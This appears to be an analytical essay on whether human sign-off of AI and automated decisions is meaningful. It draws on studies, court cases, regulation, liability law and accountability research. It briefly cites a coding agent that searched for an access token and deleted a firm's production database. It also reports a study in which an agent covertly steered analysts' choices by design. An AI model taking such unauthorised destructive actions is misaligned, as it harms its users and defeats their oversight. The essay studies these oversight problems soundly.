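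*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reports a study in which fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four analytical decisions and then recommend whether to expand the programme or end it. One decision was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs. Another was whether to count every farm equally or give larger producers more weight. Both options were reasonable in each decision. A separate coin flip for each analyst and decision determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this, and the agent made the best honest case it could for that option.

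On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Switching the result of the coin flip therefore raised the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points, from 14% to 86%.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, 17 points, which could be chance. But Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, found that the coin flips on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This finding was exploratory and needs repeating. If it holds, the agent influenced the conclusion mainly through the earlier decisions, and a manager who asked only whether the analyst had made the final decision independently could easily have missed that influence.

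The analysts did not seem to notice this. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so they weren't confused in general about what had happened.

This is a problem for any sign-off that relies on an attestation. Many of these analysts would have sincerely signed a statement for their employer that the recommendation reflected their own professional judgment. An investigator can check a surgeon's claim to have been in the operating room against the room's log, but outside an experiment with coin flips, no comparable record shows whose judgment an analysis reflects.

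The trial doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted a bad choice. Every option was defensible, so there were no errors to catch, and going along with a competent colleague on a close question is often sensible. The stakes were also fictional. Indifference doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though, because the agent's lean made analysts who had already taken a side 53 points more likely to switch. The agent would have argued just as well for the other side if the coin had landed differently. So even if its arguments were good and the analysts were right to be persuaded, the approval of an expert who worked this way adds little independent evidence that the analysis is right.

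### More than anyone can read

Both studies gave people small amounts of material, but in ordinary work the volume alone can make a proper review impossible. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce.

The averages hide large differences between departments. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the study's estimates of how long one person would need to read a week's output at 250 words a minute. The estimates are 12 hours for marketing, 26 for legal and policy, 43 for finance, and 424 for engineering and research. The finance figure is slightly more than a standard working week, and the engineering and research figure is more than twice the 168 hours in a full week.

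The calculation that exposed Cigna's medical directors also applies here. At 250 words a minute, 424 hours of reading is more than six million words. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through 9% of it, and one who read for an hour a day would get through about 1%. Nobody needs to read all of it, since much of an agent's output is intermediate work that a person would never have shown a colleague. But an engineer who signs off on a week of agents' work has, at best, looked at a selection of it.

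Waiting for people also slows the work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reported that agents in Anthropic's Claude sessions spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person. Without the waiting, the same sessions would finish five times as fast. Permission prompts can't be the main cause, because auto mode is already the default inside the company, and an agent that has finished its work also waits until somebody gives it more. Still, that number gives employers a strong reason to want faster answers, and someone with several agents waiting has little reason to linger over any one request.

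The requests don't arrive in order of importance either. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to children, who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they ask for help with a bleeding finger. A permission prompt has a similar defect if it looks the same whether the command lists files or deletes them.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time. People who hand over most of their work get less practice and lose track of the details, so they become less able to judge the output as the amount of it grows. Much of the evidence for this comes from other kinds of automation and from short studies of AI use. The argument fits the pilots of Air France 447, but showing how quickly programmers lose similar skills will take years of data.

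Anthropic's employees have responded by building more agents. According to Hochstein, some use one agent to review another's output, and some have an agent that sorts requests from the others and flags those that need attention. This may well be the only practical way to cope with six million words a week. But it also means that a model filters what the human reviewer sees, and if the sorting agent fails to flag a dangerous request, the engineer may never have the chance to refuse it.

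## What the law counts as human review, and who pays when an agent errs

Some companies can lawfully act on a machine's decisions only if a person approves them, as was the case at Cigna. In the EU this requirement comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Article 22 doesn't apply if a human makes the decision, so courts and regulators have had to work out how much a reviewer must do for a decision to count as human.

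### The Uber drivers

Uber told four drivers that it had permanently closed their accounts for fraud. Its software applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious behaviour, and two members of a risk team then had to agree before Uber closed an account. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's protocols required the staff to consider facts beyond what the software had found. On paper this was a strong sign-off, because either reviewer could refuse.

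In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed a lower court and held that Uber had made three of four decisions to close drivers' accounts solely by automated means. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced those three decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them respond. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible.

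The court assessed Uber's evidence of human review, but it didn't find that the risk team had never opened a file. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* notes that the court had no examples or figures showing that the Kraków-based team had spoken to suspended drivers before deciding. Records of staff overruling the software would probably have helped Uber a great deal. The ruling also didn't depend on whether the drivers had cheated, so a reviewer who approved accusations without reading them would fail the court's test even if every accusation was correct.

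Uber also had to tell the three drivers more about how it had reached the decisions, and the court rejected its argument that trade secrets justified refusing outright. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records a further ruling against Uber in October 2023, with a €584,000 penalty for failing to comply.

In August 2026, after a separate investigation, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824.99 million, over account deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated on the case. Its notice, *Automated decisions* (2026), reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or removed them for low ratings. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported that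 Uber would appeal and denied ever having automated permanent deactivations. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 European drivers for low ratings in 2021.

The fine doesn't compensate any of the drivers. A Swiss digital-rights group is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them, and another organisation, WIE International, has brought a collective claim that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. Human review would be a poor remedy there, because Uber sets a fare for every ride and nobody could examine each one in the time a passenger is willing to wait.

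### Scores that others rely on

A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having one firm's software produce a score and another firm make the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends lenders the result. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

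The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. Treating the score as only preparation for the bank's decision would also have left OQ without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA calculated it.

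Under the ruling, OQ did not have to show that the lender's staff had been careless. It was enough that the score played a determining role in the lender's decision. High agreement between a score and a lender's decisions doesn't prove carelessness, just as a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that programmers are careless. Banks have to guess how often they must depart from a score before its role is no longer determining, because the court did not say.

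### The UK's test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

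*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, explains what counts as human review. The reviewer must look at the decision while there is still time to change it, consider the relevant data, have the authority to reach a different result, and have enough training to understand the system's limits. Every decision needs this review, so checking a sample isn't enough, and helping to design the system doesn't count. Organisations should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

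The regulator found that many employers already fail this test without realising it. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruitment tool that labels applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see everyone's answers and has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator counts those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each one.

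Managers understandably skip the red applications. If 700 of 1,000 applicants are red and a proper look at each takes five minutes, reading their answers takes about 58 hours. But a manager who reads only the green applications can find weak candidates whom the tool overrated but will miss almost all the good ones whom it underrated, and it is this second kind of error that deprives someone of a job.

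An employer that doesn't want to spend the 58 hours can now often automate the rejections openly. It must then tell applicants about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. This seems better than requiring a signature from someone who has no time to review the decision properly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's Article 22 as well, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

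The UK guidance on automated decisions isn't final. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the regulator's functions on 30 September 2026, and in mid-November its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming.

The British and Dutch tests mainly cover how a reviewer works, and neither includes the share of errors the reviewer catches. The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, recognises in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), which announced its guidance, that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome. Regulators could ask companies to plant known errors among the cases, as airports do, but so far they have emphasised authority, training and records.

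### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the reviewer. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" AI, which includes software for hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, notice when the system behaves abnormally, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system.

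Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Either company can be fined for breaches, up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower). The Act sets no fine for an employee who oversees the system badly.

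None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force that July postponed them, The National Law Review reported. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Articles 14 and 26 cover most of what an error catcher needs: evidence, competence and the power to refuse. Neither explicitly requires enough time for review, and the closest they come is requiring "support". Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of automation bias, but much of the bias comes from the system's design and the conditions in which people use it, and the deployer controls those conditions. For example, a provider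 in Munich can't do much about a hospital in Lyon that gives its radiologists 200 scans a day.

Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the law should target awareness of automation bias. An awareness requirement is hard to enforce because a regulator would have to establish what an overseer was aware of, and knowing about a bias may not prevent it. (Reeves, the Butler Snow partner, had received repeated warnings about invented citations.) They ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly, and propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI.

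Laux also co-wrote *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe. This definition is much closer to the catch rate than Article 14's list of abilities is.

The Act requires a sign-off in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Requiring separate checks is sensible, but two signers may not be enough, since Uber's risk team also had two.

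A coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would usually fall outside the high-risk category, because the Act classifies systems mostly by the area of life they affect. Singapore's framework for agentic AI focuses on the agent's actions instead. Besides the high-stakes and irreversible steps already mentioned, it suggests requiring approval when an agent behaves unusually, such as entering a database outside its task, or reaches a limit the user has set, such as a maximum purchase. It also advises companies to give the approver an easy-to-understand request rather than a raw log. At PocketOS, these checkpoints would have covered both the search for an access token and the deletion. But the framework is voluntary, and ignoring it does not by itself make a company liable.

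### Who compensates the victim

Someone harmed by an AI agent will usually seek compensation first from the firm that deployed it, which is easier to identify than the reviewer and more likely to have money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, even though no employee had approved the chatbot's answer.

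California has put a similar principle into statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still use other defences, such as disputing causation, arguing that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or arguing that another person, possibly the reviewer, was partly at fault. UK regulators take a similar view of autonomy in data protection. In *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, Hodge (2026) reported the ICO's warning that firms stay responsible for personal data even when AI acts by itself.

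In the EU, victims will soon have a stronger claim against the maker. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove negligence. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, emphasises that courts must presume the causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. The victim must still show that the link is likely.

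The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but only for individuals and not for data they use professionally. A family whose photographs an agent deleted might therefore have a claim, while PocketOS would not.

Under the directive, a reviewer's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If a defective medical AI recommends ten times the right dose and a nurse approves it without looking, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of that from the hospital afterwards. Compensation can fall if the injured person was at fault.

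A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who had to prove fault, including those suing firms that used AI carelessly. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, which leaves victims of a careless deployer dependent on each country's ordinary negligence law. Even the draft's preamble excluded cases in which the AI only gave advice and a person assessed it before acting, on the reasoning that the harm could be traced to a human act. A company could have used a reviewer's signature to argue that this exclusion covered its case.

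### What the reviewer risks

A reviewer can be convicted of a crime while the company compensates the victim's family. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was streaming a television show. As Htin recounts, Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

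Employers can also dismiss a reviewer, and in most US states they don't need to show negligence. A licensed professional may face a disciplinary board as well. These consequences can matter more to the reviewer than a lawsuit.

Whether the employer can make the reviewer repay the damages depends on local law. In the English case *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver negligently injured a fellow employee, who was his father. The employer's insurers paid the father, and the country's highest court allowed them to recover the money from the son. Insurers were embarrassed enough by the result to agree not to bring such claims in ordinary cases. California, by contrast, generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur directly from doing their jobs.

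### Whether approval moves liability

Employees who click "approve" usually do not take on the liability, although people often assume they do. Outside professionals sometimes do, and customers who approve actions on their own systems are the most likely to.

| Who approved the action | Whom the victim can usually pursue | What the approval changes |
|---|---|---|
| An employee of the deploying firm | The firm | Little for the victim; the employee may lose the job |
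| An independent professional | The firm and perhaps the professional | It may add a second defendant |
| The customer who suffers the loss | The agent's supplier | The customer's own fault may reduce or defeat the claim |

Vicarious liability explains the first row. If a court found a firm 60% at fault for a deletion and its employee 40%, the firm would normally owe the victim the whole amount, because it also answers for the employee's share. The approval may even make the firm's position worse, because the victim can point to a named employee who had the command on screen and let it run, and no longer has to rely on showing that the firm set up the agent carelessly.

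In the last row, a permission prompt does the most to shift a loss. If Jer Crane had approved the deletion at PocketOS, it would have been much harder to blame Cursor, Anthropic or the hosting provider. The supplier's contract may already limit what it owes, and it could also point to the approval. So the companies that sell agents have a legal reason to favor permission prompts, even if the prompts catch very few errors.

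No court appears to have divided liability between a firm that deployed an AI agent and the person who approved the agent's action. That may be partly because a victim who can collect full damages from the firm has no reason to care how liability is divided.

The nearest comparison is a car crash case. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found a driver 67% at fault and Tesla 33% at fault for a Florida crash that killed one person and injured another. The car's Autopilot system was on, and the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company, bringing its total bill to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. The driver was supervising the car much as a person supervises an agent, but he was Tesla's customer, not its employee, so Tesla did not have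 to answer for his share of the fault.

### The argument over negligence

Htin thinks negligence law should focus on the firms. If a regulator or employer gives people a monitoring task they can't perform reliably, the law turns them into what Htin calls a "liability sponge" when they fail (much the same idea as Elish's moral crumple zone). On this view, a deployer would be negligent if it put a person in charge of an AI without designing the work around human attention and without training that person for the system's failures.

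There is a good case for holding the reviewer responsible too. A long-established rule in US law requires anyone who takes on a task that protects other people to do it with reasonable care, at least where physical harm could result. A reviewer who never looks is careless in the ordinary sense of the word. It would be odd to excuse all reviewers because people are generally inattentive, when some, like LoDuca, could have found the problem in a few minutes.

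Htin analyses these duties with the Learned Hand formula, under which a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Htin argues that the burden approaches infinity when a doctor has to verify a pattern that only the AI can detect. This is true of checking that one output, but the hospital can take other precautions, such as testing the system on scans with known diagnoses. It would be strange if a firm could escape liability by giving its reviewer a task they could not do.

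The formula can give different results for the firm and the reviewer. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a month, and ten of them are dangerous and would cost $20,000 each, for an expected loss of $200,000. Checking every action for five minutes would take 833 hours, which is about five full-time jobs and costs roughly $42,000 at $50 an hour. If the employees caught half of the dangerous actions, they would save $100,000, so the firm is negligent if it neither hires them nor finds something cheaper that works as well. But a single reviewer who works 160 hours a month has less than a minute for each action and can't hire more staff, so missing a dangerous action under those conditions is weak evidence of personal carelessness.

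The answer changes if the firm sends the same reviewer one request a day, which a person can check properly, and today's request would delete a production database. Five minutes of checking costs about $4. If there is even a 1% chance that the deletion is a mistake, with the same $20,000 loss, the expected harm is $200, and approving the request unread is plainly negligent.

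## When liability makes signers careful and when it empties the review

The Learned Hand formula compares the cost of checking with all the harm that checking would prevent. A signer deciding whether to read something properly faces a different calculation, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Reading carefully benefits the signer only if the work contains an error, the extra care would catch it, someone would otherwise have traced the error back to the signer, and this would have cost the signer something. For a signer who considers only their own interests, a careful read pays when:

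error rate × gain in catch rate × chance of being held to account × personal loss > cost of the time

Suppose that 0.2% of items are wrong and that a skim catches almost none of the errors, while a careful read catches about 60% of them, a gain in catch rate of 60 percentage points. If an error gets through, the signer has a 5% chance of being held liable and losing $50,000. Reading an item carefully therefore saves the signer an expected 0.002 × 0.6 × 0.05 × $50,000 = $3. If the read takes six minutes and the signer's time is worth $60 an hour, it costs $6, so the signer skims. But if each error does $50,000 of harm, a careful read would have prevented $60 of expected harm, ten times its cost.

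The signer would start reading if the personal loss rose above $100,000 or the chance of being held to account rose above 10%. Other changes can also tip the balance:

| Change | Value of a careful read to the signer | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 | $6 | Skims |
| The employer plants errors in 1% of items and docks $1,000 for each one missed | $9 | $6 | Reads |
| Clearer evidence cuts the careful read to two minutes | $3 | $2 | Reads |
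| Logs of what the signer opened raise the chance of being held to account to 15% | $9 | $6 | Reads |
| The employer pays all damages | $0 | $6 | Skims |

If an employer pays all the damages, it bears the loss, and the signer's only personal reason to read carefully is the risk of losing the job. Suppose victims recover from the employer for half of all errors, because a company is easier to find and more worth suing than a signer. Each careful read then saves the employer $30, which justifies spending $6 on it, but the employer still has to make sure the signer reads, because a signature doesn't prove it. If victims recover for only 5% of errors, each read saves the employer $3, and it has no more reason to pay for one than the signer had.

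Reading 300 items a day at six minutes each would take 30 hours, so no penalty can make a signer read them all carefully. If the personal loss were $1 million, each read would be worth $60 to the signer, but an eight-hour day would still allow only 80. The signer would probably refuse the other 220 if allowed to. A signer who can't refuse has good reason to leave, and the job may then go to someone with less to lose.

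### When errors are rare

The penalty needed to make a signer careful grows as the AI makes fewer errors. In the example, it is $100,000 when 0.2% of items are wrong. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.02%, the penalty rises to $1 million, and at 0.002% it is $10 million, which is more than almost any signer owns.

Rewards have the same problem. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) consider a company that pays people to correct an AI's output according to the accuracy of the final result. They prove that if pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the amount needed to sustain any given effort grows at least as fast as one divided by the AI's error rate. Random spot checks don't solve this, because a worker who submits the AI's answers untouched will pass almost all of them. More elaborate bonuses might slow the growth but can't stop it. Planting errors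 solves the problem in their model, because the worker's effort then depends on how often the company plants an error and how much it pays for catching one. The proof assumes rational workers who know these rates, and Yin and colleagues note that whether workers can recognise planted errors matters in practice.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when checking an AI's draft is worthwhile at all. If the average time needed to find an error is κ, a missed error costs c and a repair costs R, all in minutes, then checking pays only when the draft's error rate exceeds:

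κ / (c − R)

With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, the threshold is about 0.85%. This worker counts the full 600 minutes, even if someone else has to spend them. A signer who expects to bear only 5% of those minutes counts 30, which raises the threshold to 5 / (30 − 10), or 25%, so that signer would not start checking until more than one draft in four was wrong.

Both formulas depend on the signer's estimate of the error rate, which may be far from the true rate. LoDuca trusted Schwartz and presumably put the chance of invented cases at about zero. His expected penalty would then have stayed near zero even with a larger fine, so heavier sanctions would have done little to make him look the cases up. This may partly explain why a clear effect of court sanctions on fake citations is hard to find.

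Lijo also tested the effect of a mistaken belief about the error rate, using an AI model to review AI-written briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When told that the drafter made errors one-tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment used one model with explicit instructions about costs, so it doesn't show how people behave. But a company that replaces a human signer with a second model may find that the second model also skims if told that errors are rare.

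### Audit partners who sign by name

Company audits offer a real-world test of whether personal accountability makes signers more careful. An audit firm checks a company's accounts, and one of its partners, the engagement partner, leads the work. In some countries, this partner used to sign only the firm's name. Several of these countries later required the partner's own name. If an audit went wrong, the partner should then have been more likely to be held to account and to suffer greater damage to their reputation.

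The UK required audit partners to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) compared audits before and after the change. Abnormal accruals fell. These are the parts of reported profit that rest on accounting estimates and that the company's circumstances don't explain, so large ones can be a sign that managers are manipulating the figures. Companies also became less likely to meet an earnings threshold, which managers sometimes manipulate profits to reach. The results were generally similar in comparisons with matched American companies and with companies elsewhere in Europe, so the financial crisis is less likely to explain the whole change.

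Audit fees also rose significantly, as one would expect if partners had started doing more work. But partners could also have charged more for the added personal risk without changing the audit.

The Netherlands had no tradition of personal signatures when it introduced a similar requirement. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, compared Dutch audits before and after the change, and with audits in the UK, which had not adopted its own rule at the same time. They found no substantial change in quality, and their statistical tests suggested they would probably have detected an economically significant one.

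The United States chose a weaker version. Since 31 January 2017, audit firms have had to name the engagement partner on a form filed with the audit regulator, the PCAOB, within 35 days after the audit report first appears in a filing. The partner still signs only the firm's name on the report. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, studied the first year of this rule. Several measures of audit quality had improved since the year before, and other researchers had credited the rule with a similar improvement. But a general trend could have produced the same pattern, so Cunningham's team added two control groups: companies that had already named the partner publicly at their annual meetings, and companies whose auditors had reported shortly before the rule took effect.

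Against these controls, eight of the nine measures showed no statistically significant effect. On the ninth, companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner relative to good news. Fees rose about 4% compared with the first control group, but not significantly compared with the second. The results rule out effects larger than a third of a standard deviation on the eight measures, but a modest improvement is still possible.

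Cunningham and colleagues suggest several reasons why the American results might differ from the British ones. A name on a separate form may not make a partner feel as responsible as a signature on the report. American partners were also already exposed to lawsuits and PCAOB sanctions, while the UK prohibits class actions, so naming the American partners may have added little. The audit firm and the regulator already knew who led each audit. In the formula, publishing a name matters only if it allows someone to hold the partner accountable who previously could not.

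The Dutch study complicates this explanation, because Dutch partners did have to sign the report and their audits still did not noticeably improve. All three studies may also have missed an effect, since nobody can observe how many errors an auditor overlooks. Cunningham's team would have preferred to count misstatements that companies later corrected, but these take more than two years on average to come to light, so the team used estimates of how likely a misstatement was. The evidence so far only weakly supports the idea that a personal signature makes an already accountable professional more careful.

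Investors don't seem to have cared much about the American disclosure either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) notes that early studies found no significant market reaction when the forms appeared. British analysts may have been more interested. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (2017) found that more of them followed UK companies after the signature requirement, relative to companies in countries that already had one. But a signature can reassure analysts without affecting the audit.

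### Experiments on accountability

Laboratory experiments let researchers vary how accountable people are and count the errors directly. An experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA, shows how large automation bias can be. Eighty students did a simulated flying task, half of them with an automated aid that alerted them to events. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the researchers had told them that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always right.

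In a 2000 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reported a similar result with 52 students who had to identify targets in simulated combat. Students with a less reliable aid made more errors only when they were not held accountable.

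Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that the researcher was in the room during these earlier experiments, acting as an authority figure. Someone approving an agent's actions at home has no such person watching. In Wilkins's own experiment, 40 people played a computer simulation without an authority figure present, and those who expected an interview afterwards got significantly different scores from the others. But the others had been told that nobody was collecting data, which made them less accountable than most signers are.

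The results were less encouraging with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation, but this doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Like American audit partners, pilots already have a great deal to lose from a mistake, so an experimenter can't raise the stakes much.

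The kind of accountability also matters. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a research review, found that accountability helped most when people learned before deciding that they would have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they didn't know. People who know the audience's views may just do what it wants. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. An employee whose manager wants 400 affidavits signed by the end of the day knows what the audience wants. A judge is a more demanding audience, but might only question the employee a year later.

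Psychologists also distinguish between process accountability, or answering for how one reached a decision, and outcome accountability, or answering for how it turned out. Process accountability did better in most early experiments. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, list studies in which it led to more thorough searches for information and better-calibrated probability estimates. But they warn that participants usually didn't know which procedures the evaluators would approve of, so they had to think for themselves. In an organisation with a checklist, people can satisfy the evaluator by completing it. Process accountability can then become a ritual, especially if the checklist leaves out the step that would find the error.

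Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a much longer experiment in which more than a thousand people spent ten months forecasting world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. Those who had to answer for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who had to answer for their reasoning, and the gap widened over time. But making people answer for their reasoning was better at getting them to share useful knowledge.

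This supports legal liability, which usually begins with a bad outcome, less than it seems to. The forecasters could answer up to 137 questions and learn from their mistakes. An engineer who seals drawings may never see one fail, and learns very little from a career without failures, because nearly all of the buildings would have stood up without the review. When errors are rare, it seems better to judge signers on whether they did a check that could have found the error, even though a signer can sometimes meet that standard without paying much attention.

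### When two people share a check

Adding a second signer is a common response to a missed error, but it gives each signer someone else to rely on. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, had people monitor an automated system either alone or with a partner. When partners expected to be evaluated only as a team, each made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even their combined results were no better than one person's. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, each monitored about as well as someone working alone, and the second person became useful.

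This suggests that joint liability could make two signers less careful than separate liability would. If each thinks the other will have caught any error, each expects fewer errors to remain and has less to gain from reading carefully. The supervisors in *Johnson v. Dunn* seem to have made roughly this mistake about each other's citations.

People also rely on machines as partners. Cymek and colleagues (2023, *Lean back or lean in?*) asked 42 students to look for defects in images of circuit boards. About half of them received boards that a robot had already inspected, with the defects marked. The robot was right for the first three-quarters of the experiment, then missed five defects in the last quarter. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

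The students who followed the robot still inspected almost the entire surface of every board, took their time and reported working hard, but they apparently looked at defects without noticing them. An employer that logged how long each student spent and which areas they viewed would have found nothing wrong. Logs can show that someone approved a claim in nine seconds, but not whether a slower reviewer was paying attention.

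### How a review becomes empty

The incentive formula multiplies its terms, so one term near zero is enough to make careful reading pointless. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of research on such agents, warns that a workflow can include a person who sees too little, arrives too late, lacks the resources to check or has no authority to stop the work. The earlier cases show similar failures, plus two more closely related to liability.

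When the volume is high enough, no signer can read everything they sign. Cigna's medical directors and GMAC's Jeffrey Stephan would have needed several days to review what they signed in one. Their employers had set up the work that way, so a heavier penalty on the signers alone would mostly have made their jobs harder to fill.

A signer with no power to refuse gains nothing from finding an error. Wells Fargo employees who complained about their workload were only given less time. Sometimes the signer can object but has no real alternative. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. When the drone got into trouble, an AI system left them with six, four, two or one possible actions. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever they did. People with one action felt less responsible than the others, while people with two felt about as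 responsible as people with six.

All the participants could also reject every action, but they rarely did, probably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. An "approve" button beside a "deny" button may offer just as little choice if denying a request stops the whole job. The study measured how responsible people felt but didn't test whether feeling less responsible made them careless. People with only one action made the best decisions, because the AI always left the right one available in the earlier rounds. If the AI is that reliable, however, the person seems to add little.

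Some signers have time and authority but no independent evidence. Ochoa could have read the physician assistant's chart for an hour without finding a symptom that it didn't mention. Seeing an AI's answer first can weaken independence further. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 difficult questions on which the AI was often wrong. Showing people the AI's top two answers made them much more accurate when the AI was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong. This pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers.

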